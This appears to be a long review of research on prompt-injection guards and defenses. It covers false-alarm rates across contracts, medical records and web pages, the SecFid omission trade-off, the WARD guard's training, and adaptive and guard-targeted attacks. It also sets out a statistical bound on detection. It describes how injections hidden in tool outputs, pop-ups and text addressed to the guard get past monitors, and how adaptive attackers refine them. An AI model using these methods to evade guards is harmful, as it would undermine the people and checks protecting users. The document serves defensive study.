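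| Guard | Private contracts flagged | Public contracts flagged | Attacks caught, private | Attacks caught, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 0.2% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Five word patterns | 0.3% | 0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

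At its default threshold, Deepset flagged every public contract. Choosing a threshold for contracts limits false alarms, but even the best guard then misses more than 60% of the attacks. The word filter caught two of the nine attacks with almost no false alarms, and no guard had both fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks.

False alarms add up over a long contract, as they do over an agent's task. The median contract has 13 chunks, and an FPR of 1% per chunk would flag about 12% of contracts of that length if the errors were independent. For some guards, though, up to 97% of the variation in scores came from differences between contracts. A company with long or heavily formatted contracts could therefore get worse service for reasons unrelated to risk.

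Legal wording explains some of the false alarms. Putting "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof," a standard legal phrase, in front of short test instructions raised ProtectAI v2's average score from 0.54 to nearly 1. The best-known injection phrase had the same effect. The legal phrase hardly changed most of the other guards' scores, so their false alarms on contracts must have other causes.

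General-purpose language models did much better. Heimann and colleagues used two Claude models to check whether each chunk contained text meant to manipulate an automated reader. In the cheapest effective arrangement, the smaller model, Haiku 4.5, screened everything and the larger one, Opus 4.8, reviewed only what Haiku had flagged. This caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

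The second check reduced false positives most for harmless instructions to an AI. The team added a clause requiring any AI reviewer to include the contract's effective date in its answers. Haiku alone flagged the clause in 80% of contracts, and the two models together flagged it in none.

The evidence for zero false alarms is weaker than it looks. Haiku's reported FPRs on the two collections, 1.67% and 5.00%, correspond to one and three contracts out of 60, so the samples used for the language models were probably small. Zero false alarms on 60 contracts would be consistent with a true FPR of up to about 5%.

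### Medical records

PIDS-Bench's low false-positive rates in medicine don't extend to every kind of guard. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested general safety guards, which look for harmful requests rather than injections, on 1,000 benign clinical questions. Llama Guard 3 blocked 7.4% of them, ShieldGemma 5.3% and Granite Guardian 3.8%. OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 0.2%, but it caught just 46% of the high-risk questions, while the other three caught about 95% or more.

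In medicine, injection detectors have more trouble with missed attacks than with false alarms. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) studied systems in which several AI agents discuss a patient's case before answering. On 591 exam cases, one such system answered 89.3% correctly when there was no attack, and adding Prompt Guard 2 or DataSentinel didn't change that figure. Since the system gives no answer when a detector flags a record, false alarms must have been very rare. But Prompt Guard 2 only reduced the attack success rate from 26.8% to 18.7%, and DataSentinel only reduced it to 18.3%.

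Many of the attacks the detectors missed read like ordinary clinical notes. One kind falsely reported that a team of specialists had agreed on a treatment. Such a note contains no instruction for a detector to find, and is arguably misinformation rather than an injection.

Sakib and colleagues therefore designed a defense that checks medical claims instead of looking for attacks:

1. A small model separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
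2. A larger model checks whether any of those judgments supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings.
4. The defense removes unsupported judgments, and the system answers again.

The defense cut attack success to 3.7%, and accuracy without an attack was 89.0%. But it also removed some true notes. Adding a correct expert note to each case raised accuracy to 98% without the defense, but only 93% with it. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defense, but accuracy reached only 52% with it. The defense keeps a judgment only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to discard expert advice on the questions where the model most needs help. These results come from exam questions and benchmark cases, and real patient records are longer and messier.

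### Software documentation and tool outputs

In software, some false alarms come from formatting and are easy to remove. Liu ran guards on passages from README files, the introductory documents of software projects. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of them, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 9.8%. The passages PIGuard flagged were full of tables, badges and links, not instructions. After Liu removed the markup, PIGuard's rate fell to 5.6% and ProtectAI v2's fell to 4.2%.

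Giving a guard the source of each text can help even more. Sheltron, a small guard built for agents, accepts a source label with each text. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless tool outputs in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, when Liu labeled them "other" and 4.4% when they were labeled as tool results.

These fixes don't make a guard much better at recognizing attacks. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool outputs and set the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of injections and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

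Training data from the field can help, but the format of the examples matters. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark, with the surrounding emails, tables or code. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's test attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's attacks inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. A developer who wants a guard for a particular field therefore needs examples of that field's documents as well as examples of attacks.

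### Training a guard from a few examples

Kholkar and Ahuja designed CAPTURE for developers who have only a handful of examples from a new application. It covers six assistants, for shopping, travel, movies, stocks, Covid-19 and Python programming. For each, they took 60 questions from a public dataset, divided them between training, validation and testing, and had GPT-4o expand each group to 100. They combined these questions with attacks to test detection, and with harmless requests containing NotInject's trigger words to test over-defense.

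The same guard's false positive rate varied widely between applications. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27.1% of the benign Python prompts and 82.3% of the benign travel prompts, while Deepset flagged all of the Python prompts and 16.9% of the travel prompts.

Some of the other results look like mistakes. In five of the six applications, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of benign prompts. Reversing those verdicts would make it almost perfect, which suggests that the labels may have been swapped in the test. Fmops missed every attack and raised no false alarms, although it had flagged about two thirds of ordinary benign text in Li and Liu's test. Kholkar and Ahuja don't explain either result.

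CaptureGuard is a guard made up of three separate encoders, one each for Python, movies and stocks. Each was trained on generated examples for its application and on the public datasets used to train InjecGuard. On test examples from the same generator, each encoder missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of benign prompts.

CaptureGuard did less well outside its own applications, flagging about 21% of NotInject sentences compared with about 13% for InjecGuard, even though its training data used NotInject's trigger words. CAPTURE covers only direct injections in single messages, so it can't show whether a few examples would be enough for a guard that reads contracts or patient records.

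### Security work

Security tools have to read hostile material, and making them more cautious can make them treat everything as suspicious. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) studies language models that decide whether a website is a phishing site, a fake page designed to steal passwords or other information. A phishing site's owner can hide instructions in the page to influence the verdict. The paper's defense tells the model to distrust the page's contents, gives it the real web domains of known brands, and checks the format of its answer.

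They ran four models on 250 ordinary but little-visited websites to see how often each wrongly called one a phishing site.

| Model | FPR with a basic prompt | FPR with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The results for the first three models changed by only a few websites each, which could be due to chance. Gemma 3, the smallest model, went from flagging about 16 sites to 63. A defense that is practical with one model can therefore be unusable with another.

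Koide and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a success for the attacker, because it interrupts automated detection. A false positive can be the attacker's goal, since attackers can provoke refusals in order to stop AI malware analysis. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports a real case of this.

### When a model drops text it should have kept

A model trained to resist injections can leave out part of a text, which is harder to notice than a blocked document or a refusal. For example, if a user asks for a translation of an email that contains a request, the model should translate the request without carrying it out. A model that has learned to disregard instructions in documents may skip that sentence, and a test that measures only attack success would count the omission as a good result.

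Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, built the SecFid benchmark to detect such omissions. Each of its 1,168 examples hides a question in a document that the model has to translate, edit or search for names. For instance, the user might ask for a list of the universities in a document that contains a question about the location of another university. There are three main outcomes:

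- **Executed:** the model answers the hidden question.
- **Processed:** the model treats the question as part of the document and adds the university to its list.
- **Ignored:** the model leaves that university out.

Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of examples in which the model doesn't execute the question, and fidelity as the share in which the model doesn't ignore the question. None of the 48 configurations they tested scored highly on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. After SecAlign training, its security rose to 99.3% and fidelity fell to 71.0%.

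SecAlign looks better in the full results than on those two scores alone. The rows in the table don't add up to 100% because a model can both execute and process a question, and some outputs fit none of the three outcomes.

| Model | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
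| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The fidelity score counts any output that isn't an omission, even one in which the model abandons its task to answer the hidden question, so it overstates how well the undefended models do. SecAlign made both models safer and raised the share of examples they processed correctly, although it caused many more omissions. DefensiveTokens, another defense, made the smaller Llama model almost as secure but caused it to ignore the hidden text in more than half of the examples. The two defenses would look nearly equal if only attack success were measured.

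Hermon and colleagues reduced the omissions by further training the smaller SecAlign model with preference tuning, which trains a model to favor the better of two outputs. They ranked processing a hidden question above ignoring it, and ignoring it above executing it. On 141 new examples of familiar tasks, the share of hidden questions the model ignored fell from 17.7% to 9.2%, and it still executed none of them. On editing, which the extra training didn't cover, the share ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%.

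This is only a partial remedy, because the tuned model still dropped the hidden text in about one editing example in six. The tests also covered only one small model and used fixed attacks of the same general kind as those in training.

The team also tested models as agents, with the hidden text inside tool outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted all 252 attacks, with fidelity between 53.2% and 72.6%. The two undefended Llama models had lower security (72% to 73%) and lower fidelity (41% to 44%). Better models can therefore improve both security and fidelity, although even the best of these ignored the hidden text in more than a quarter of cases.

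### Comparing the costs of errors

Shire and Kim point out that a block at a gateway is final, because the text never reaches the language model, which therefore can't correct the guard's mistake. But if the application reports the block, the user knows that something went wrong and can ask a person to release the document.

A refusal by the language model itself is often less disruptive than a block by the guard, because the user may be able to rephrase the request. In an automated system, no user is there to rephrase it, so a refusal can be as disruptive as a block.

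A silent omission can do the most harm, even though it loses the least text. The reader of a translated contract has no reason to suspect that an obligation is missing and may sign the contract. The studies don't measure this harm in money or injuries, so any ranking of the three errors depends on the application.

Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a lawyer instead of blocking the contract. A false alarm then takes some of the lawyer's time, but the alerts still have to be rare. If a guard flagged 60.6% of harmless contracts, as ProtectAI v2 did, lawyers would probably soon ignore its alerts.

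Hermon and colleagues show how these costs could determine a threshold. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of letting an attack take control, and C_fid the cost of dropping a harmless passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of αC_sec, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid. Removal is therefore the better choice when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

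The threshold is 90% for a translation service whose operator considers a missing sentence nine times as bad as a successful attack. For an agent that can move money, a successful attack might be 99 times as bad as a missing sentence, so the threshold would be 1%.

The formula requires a real probability, and Biswas's results show that a guard's score can be a poor substitute. A team would first have to calibrate the guard on its own documents and at its own base rate. The formula also allows only two actions, keeping the passage or removing it. Hermon and colleagues note that a system may have other options, such as keeping the text but giving it no authority over what the model does.

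## What happens when attackers adapt or address the guard itself?

Most of the results so far come from fixed attacks. A real attacker may be able to see that an injection failed, change it and try again. If the guard is a language model, the attacker can also address the injection to the guard.

### Why a fixed test overstates security

An attacker can usually achieve the same goal with many different texts. A fixed test measures the guard's recall, which is the share of attacks in the test set that it flags. An adaptive attacker needs only one text that the guard misses and that also works on the protected model. A guard with 99% recall on a fixed test could therefore fail against every patient attacker, if each attack goal has at least one such text and it isn't too hard to find.

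*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses in AgentDojo, including PIGuard, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel. The adaptive attackers knew how each defense worked and revised their injections after seeing the result of each attempt. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the most effective attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. With a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points. Some of the gap may come from the choice of tasks, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the team had selected as vulnerable.

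He and colleagues argue that these defenses check whether a text resembles known injections, and an attacker can make the text look different without changing its goal. The best-known result of this kind comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the study of twelve defenses whose findings Willison relays.

An adaptive test can also overstate security if the attacker is too weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train agents to resist injections, describes an automated attacker that learns from its successes. Against most of the models and defenses tested, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't count these failures as evidence of robustness and treats resistance to adaptive attacks as an open question.

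### How success grows with the number of attempts

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a guard helps as an attacker keeps trying. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, trained a small guard mostly on injections found on real websites. The guard outputs only a score, so it can't carry out an injection's instructions. They placed it in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and attacked the agent on 1,024 tasks. The attacker started with the original injection, saw how the agent responded, and could make up to 64 attempts per task.

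| Attempts allowed | Tasks attacked successfully, no guard | Tasks attacked successfully, with guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original injection) | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, so it would look strong on a fixed test. But after 64 attempts, attacks that got past it had succeeded on 82.8% of the tasks.

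Success increased partly because the attacker learned between attempts. If every attempt had the same 1.4% chance as the first, eight attempts would have succeeded on only about 10% of tasks, not 60%. Much of what the attacker learned was how to control the agent, since success rose just as steeply without a guard. Later attempts helped less. If all tasks were equally vulnerable and each attempt independent, a 60% success rate after eight attempts would mean nearly 100% after 64. The measured rate was 84%, which suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

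So the guard mostly delayed the attacker, raising the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed attack as 64 attempts. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of clean tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. The delay is more useful to an operator who can notice repeated failed attempts and cut the attacker off.

Combining different detectors might keep a guard effective for longer as attackers adapt. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran a very small test in which the attacker knew one detector's code and thresholds. That detector's recall fell from 100% to zero on 20 inputs adapted to it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. Because the inputs were adapted to only one detector, the result doesn't show how the set would do against an attacker who adapts to all of them.

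### Guards that can follow instructions

A generative guard, by contrast, can obey a guard-targeted injection and call a malicious page harmless.

A model trained to recognize injections may still be fooled this way, because recognizing an injection and resisting it are different abilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had fifteen models classify web pages and, separately, carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had correctly flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

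Developers can train a guard specifically against such text. The most thorough attempt is *WARD*, which Cao, Chen and colleagues published in May 2026. Several of them had also worked on WebAgentGuard.

### WARD's three training stages

WARD comes in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. It runs alongside a web agent and reads the user's task, the text of the page and a screenshot. It then writes a short analysis, names the attack's goal and location, and labels the page malicious or benign.

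The first stage teaches ordinary detection. Cao and colleagues had an agent carry out tasks on hundreds of popular websites and saved the pages it visited. They also built ten imitation platforms, such as email and social media sites, where attacks could appear in messages and comments. For each page, a language model wrote one malicious insertion and one benign one for the same kind of place, such as a pop-up or a comment. The benign one suited the page but had no attack goal. This produced 177,585 samples, 49% of them malicious.

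The second stage covers injections that target the guard. The team added text addressed to the guard to 10,500 malicious samples from the first stage. They trained the guard on these and 10,500 benign samples, so that it wouldn't simply learn to flag more pages.

**The third stage** improves an attacker and the guard in turn. The attacker is Gemini 3 Flash, which receives the guard's reasoning and keeps a record of what has worked on each site. It gets up to five attempts per sample. A validator, also Gemini 3 Flash, discards attempts that are too weak or no longer serve the attack's goal. After ten successes on a site, the attacker moves to the next. The guard then trains on the successful attacks and a proportionate number of benign pages, using the same reinforcement learning method as WebAgentGuard. It gets a reward of 1 for identifying both the label and the injection's location correctly,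 0.5 for the label alone, and 0 otherwise. This cycle ran three times, on sites that the earlier stages hadn't used.

DataSentinel also trained against a simulated attacker, but that attacker could change only one short passage shared by all the attacks in a round, whereas WARD's attacker writes a new injection for each page.

### Recall and false positives on fixed attacks

The first test used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign pages, made in the same way as WARD's training data but from websites and platforms not included in it. The attacks were fixed, and each was tried once. The table compares WARD with some of the 25 other models tested, using false-positive rates (FPRs) calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column comes from a separate test of harmless browsing.

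| Guard | Attacks caught | Benign pages flagged | Harmless agent steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, 0.8 billion | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.26% |
| WARD, 2 billion | 99.7% | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | 85.2% | 1.3% | 13.1% |
| WebAgentGuard, 4 billion | 78.4% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge | 97.4% | 16.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge | 96.5% | 3.8% | not tested |
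| DataSentinel | 42.6% | 29.6% | not tested |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 9.4% | 0% | not tested |

Both WARD models also caught every attack in four outside benchmarks. Only one of those benchmarks included benign pages, and the smaller model flagged one of the 2,682 benign pages in it.

The browsing test is stronger evidence of a low false-positive rate. Cao and colleagues ran the guards beside an agent for 7,605 steps across 802 ordinary tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. With agents based on two other models, WARD flagged between 0.20% and 0.35% of steps, and it never reduced the share of tasks completed by more than 0.4 percentage points. The drop in completed tasks may understate the interruptions, because a false alarm doesn't affect it if the agent would have failed the task anyway.

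Even so, with one attack per thousand steps and perfect recall, a 0.25% FPR would mean that only about 29% of alarms were real.

### Results with guard-targeted injections

Cao and colleagues next added text aimed at the guard to the malicious pages in all five test sets, placing it in the page's text, the screenshot or both. The attacker knew the format of each guard's answers but used one fixed text per guard. WARD's training data did not contain the text used against it. The table shows average recall over the five sets.

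| Guard | No guard-targeted text | In page text | In screenshot | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, 4 billion | 70.2% | 39.8% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion | 76.5% | 38.7% | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| WARD, 0.8 billion, first stage only | 99.4% | 62.2% | 89.1% | 65.8% |
| WARD, 2 billion, first stage only | 99.8% | 69.0% | 77.1% | 41.3% |
| WARD, both sizes, all stages | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

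After the first stage alone, WARD caught nearly every ordinary attack, but adding text in both places cut the larger model's recall to 41.3%. The second stage completely removed the weakness in this test.

On its own test set, the finished guard caught slightly more attacks with the added text than without it. It had apparently learned to treat text addressed to a guard as a sign of an attack. That is reasonable for most web pages, but security articles and software documentation can quote such text harmlessly. The second stage's benign samples were ordinary pages from the first stage, and Cao and colleagues report no test on harmless pages that quote text addressed to a guard. The perfect recall could therefore come with false alarms that nobody has measured. The result is also weak evidence of how the guard would perform against an attacker who keeps revising the text.

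### Results against adaptive attackers

The adaptive test reused the third stage's attack system on new websites and allowed up to ten attempts per sample, twice as many as in training. The attacker could again see the guard's reasoning. Within ten attempts, the attacker got past the smaller WARD model on 5.6% of samples and the larger one on 3.1%. For versions trained without the third stage, the rates were 28.8% and 21.9%. Within five attempts, the attacker almost never got past the finished models.

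The third stage clearly helped, but this test favors WARD because the attacker used the same model and method as in training. The test was also small, with percentages that fit 9 and 5 successes in 160 samples.

Cao and colleagues therefore ran a second test with PIArena, an existing attack platform. The test differs from the training in nearly every respect. Its 1,700 samples involve text tasks such as answering questions, summarizing reports and completing code, and contain no web pages. The attacker is GPT-5.1, which receives the defense's feedback. It makes five initial attempts with each of its strategies, then revises a pool of ten candidates for up to five generations.

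| Guard | Average attack success on 13 datasets |
|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 92.2% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 92.1% |
| DataSentinel | 45.7% |
| WARD, 0.8 billion | 3.2% |
| WARD, 2 billion | 3.1% |

WARD's highest attack success rate on any dataset was 9%. This would be the strongest evidence in its favor if the test also measured false alarms, but Cao and colleagues report only attack success, and a guard that flagged every text would have scored 0%. Inputs of this kind, which had no screenshots and were sometimes very long, were also new to WARD. An unfamiliar format can raise false alarms sharply, as the emails did in Fomin's tests, so WARD's low FPR on websites doesn't show whether its FPR would be low on plain text.

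### The November 2026 visual-injection benchmark

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested WARD on web attacks in which the visible text resembles an ordinary website notice. The harm comes from where the notice's button leads, which the screenshot doesn't show. In most earlier benchmarks, the injected text openly states what the attacker wants.

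The benchmark has 180 attack pages for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only screenshots and chooses where to click. A browser-use agent also gets a list of the page's buttons and links. Both used the same 8-billion-parameter model. The team ran each page three times and counted a run as a compromise if the agent completed the attacker's goal before the guard raised an alarm.

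The fixed attacker did not know which defense was in use. The adaptive attacker knew how the defense worked, but not its internal parameters, and had up to ten rounds to revise each page. After each round, it saw the defense's explanation or report. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a compromise.

| Defense | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
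|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD, 0.8 billion | 88.7% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| WARD, 2 billion | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

WARD gave almost no protection even against the fixed pages, and adaptation made the result only a few points worse, so its failure here is mainly due to distribution shift. WARD can handle pop-ups in general. On VPI-Bench pop-ups that openly state a malicious request, both versions cut the compromise rate to 0%, from 35.1% for the browser-use agent and 82.7% for the computer-use agent.

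SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, is the clearest case where testing on fixed attacks overstated security. It stopped most of those attacks, but nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether the page contains an injection. The adaptive attacker soon got around that check. DeAction checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's task. It resisted adaptation better on the browser-use agent, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs there.

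Limiting the number of attempts on a product may not help much against these attacks, because an attacker could refine them on a private copy first. Zhang and colleagues took the adapted pages that had compromised their agent in at least two of three runs and tested them on agents based on two other models, with the same defenses. Without further revision, the pages succeeded in more than 80% of runs in every configuration.

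### What retraining WARD did

Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger WARD model further on their attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the text of their pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations. They also tested harmless pop-ups based on VPI-Bench.

| Measure | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, computer-use agent | 91.5% | 0% |
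| Compromise, browser-use agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, computer-use agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, browser-use agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| Harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups flagged, computer-use agent | 0% | 45.6% |
| Harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups flagged, browser-use agent | 0% | 42.1% |

The guard stopped every attack, but its false-positive rate would make it unusable on sites with pop-ups. It's less clear that it learned to resist adaptive attackers. The original compromise rates in the table are for the fixed pages, and the paper reports neither a new adaptive attack on the retrained guard nor a test on held-out attack pages. The 0% may mean only that the guard learned to recognize the fixed pages.

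The false alarms also come entirely from pop-ups. The original WARD raised no alarms in 60 runs per agent with clean pages and cookie banners, but there is no such result for the retrained version. Its overall FPR would depend on how many of the pages users visit have pop-ups.

### A real limit or missing benign examples?

The retraining result may not reflect a direct trade between security and usability, because Zhang and colleagues mention no benign pages in the retraining data. A guard trained only on attacks can get a perfect training score by calling everything malicious. The retrained guard moved in that direction, though it didn't go quite that far. By contrast, Cao and colleagues included benign pages in all three of WARD's original training stages, and the first stage had benign pop-ups to match the malicious ones. The original guard flagged only 1.1% of the harmless notices.

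Experiments with matched benign examples support this explanation. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on attacks against AgentDojo's agents, then added two kinds of benign example: clean twins (the same moment of the same task without the injection) and look-alikes (the attack's formatting with a harmless message). The full set of additions also included attacks without the usual formatting, so that formatting alone wouldn't reveal the label. The table gives medians over six models, at the default threshold, in applications the probes were trained on.

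| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With all additions | 17% | 11% |

Each kind of example mainly reduced false alarms on its own kind of text. On this evidence, adding harmless pop-ups to WARD's retraining data should remove many of its false alarms on pop-ups.

The same experiments suggest that the additions might make probes miss more attacks in new applications. In familiar applications, probes with all the additions still caught 96% of attacks written as plain text. In new applications, their false alarm rates stayed low, at 6% for clean twins and 10% for look-alikes, but they caught only 58% of those attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for probes trained the standard way. Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attackers.

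Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested both matched examples and adaptation. They built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether an injection is present, and trained their guard on 29,500 of them. If x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ its clean copy and f the guard's score before conversion to a probability, training minimizes

½ [C(f(x⁺), 1) + C(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ log(1 + e^(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))).

The first part is the usual classification loss, where C is small when the score agrees with the label. The second part is large unless the attacked page scores well above its own clean copy. Here m sets the desired gap and λ sets the weight of the second part.

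This worked well on fixed attacks. With a strict threshold, the guard flagged 0.8% of clean pages in HTML, the code that defines a web page, and its published scores imply that it caught about 97% of attacks. On two simplified versions of the same pages, it flagged about 1% of clean pages and caught roughly 84% of attacks. GPT-5.5, given only a written prompt, flagged around 20% of clean pages. But the same guard failed to stop adaptive attacks on 84% of tasks, so matched benign examples can fix false alarms without making a guard resistant to adaptive attacks.

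Training on adaptive attacks can improve resistance without an obvious loss of usefulness, at least when the protected model itself is trained. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and reduced the success rates of two automated attackers, measured at 800 attempts, from 89.1% and 84.6% to about 12%. The model stayed about as useful on ordinary tasks as an undefended one. This result is only loosely comparable to training a guard, because a guard has to decide whether to block a page, while a model can ignore a suspicious notice and continue its task without interrupting anyone.

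There is also a real limit in the new benchmark, although it probably didn't cause most of these false alarms. WARD keeps a page's text and the names of its HTML tags, and discards the rest, apparently including the addresses that links lead to. The screenshot doesn't show those addresses either. Suppose a genuine notice and a malicious one have the same words and appearance. To the guard they are the same input x, so

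P(flag | x is malicious) = P(flag | x is benign).

On such notices, recall equals the false-positive rate whatever the training data, so adding more benign examples would reduce both together. This limit comes from what one guard receives as input, so it doesn't necessarily apply to all guards. A guard that could check the link's destination might avoid it. In the retraining test, the harmless notices had different text from the malicious ones, so the guard had some basis for telling them apart.

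Cao and colleagues found a related problem in one of WARD's failures. The injected content gave the agent false information that fitted the user's request and looked like a normal part of the website, without any suspicious instruction. They expect that a guard strict enough to flag it would also flag many helpful features on legitimate pages. Even a full view of the page might not be enough to detect such an attack, because the guard would also need a way to check whether the information was true.

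The high false-alarm rates after retraining therefore seem to come mostly from a shortage of benign examples. To check this, researchers would need to retrain the guard a second time with harmless pop-ups included, test it on websites and notices held out of training, and run another ten rounds of adaptive attack against it. If the guard then stopped the new attacks and still flagged few harmless notices, the trade-off in the first experiment was avoidable. BrowseSafe++ gives some reason to expect that false alarms would fall but that many of the adaptive attacks would get through again.

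## Is the vulnerability provably unavoidable?

No training could teach WARD to tell a malicious website notice from a genuine one that looked identical. This is the extreme case of a standard statistical bound on recall and the false-positive rate (FPR), which limits every guard when attacks and benign text overlap. Several recent papers go further and argue that no guard, or no defense of a certain kind, can stop prompt injection completely. Their arguments rest on assumptions that some real systems don't meet.

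### A limit on every guard

Let P be the distribution of benign inputs and Q the distribution of attacks. A guard flags some set of inputs, A. Its FPR is P(A), the chance that a benign input falls in that set, and its recall is Q(A). The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest gap between recall and FPR that any set could give:

TV = max over A of [Q(A) − P(A)].

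TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. No guard's recall can exceed its FPR by more than TV, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall, so

FPR + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

Suppose TV is 0.9. The two error rates then add up to at least 10%, so a guard with an FPR of 0.1% must miss at least 9.9% of attacks. For 99% recall at that FPR, TV would have to be at least 0.989. More training data or a larger model can't lower this bound, because it holds even for a guard built with exact knowledge of both distributions.

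The 9.9% is a minimum, and the actual miss rate can be much higher. Suppose the best possible guard's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, again with a TV of 0.9. At a balanced threshold, the guard has an FPR of 5% and misses 5% of attacks, which meets the bound exactly. But at an FPR of 0.1%, it misses about 42% of attacks.

TV is hard to measure for real text, but every test of a guard gives a lower limit on it. Jacob and colleagues' largest PromptShield guard caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% FPR, so the TV of their benchmark was at least 0.938. At a 0.1% FPR, the bound therefore makes a miss rate of at most 6.1% unavoidable. The guard missed 34.7% of attacks at that FPR, so the bound alone doesn't explain most of its misses.

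TV also depends on the guard's inputs. Removing information from them can lower TV but never raise it. Giving a guard the sender's verified identity or the user's request along with the text therefore never tightens the limit, and often loosens it.

### Attackers choose their own distribution

In a fixed test, Q is whatever the researchers collected, but a real attacker can choose Q to be as close to benign text as possible. If δ is the smallest TV the attacker can achieve, the attacker can force the guard's two error rates to add up to at least 1 − δ.

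*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes the same bound for detectors of AI-written text. As models write more like people, TV approaches zero and detection gets no better than guessing. An attacker who writes injections must also make the protected model do something. Copying ordinary emails word for word would bring TV to zero, but it usually wouldn't work as an attack. The bound therefore doesn't prove that δ is small. δ could be small for an application where ordinary documents are full of instructions, and close to 1 for one that accepts only dates and prices.

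The bound is less restrictive for a defender who can judge many inputs from one source together. Reliably detecting AI-written text, for example, takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples, or about 100 when TV is 0.1. A guard that judges each message separately can't benefit from this, and an attacker who succeeds on the first try gives the guard only one sample.

### When an honest message and an attack look the same

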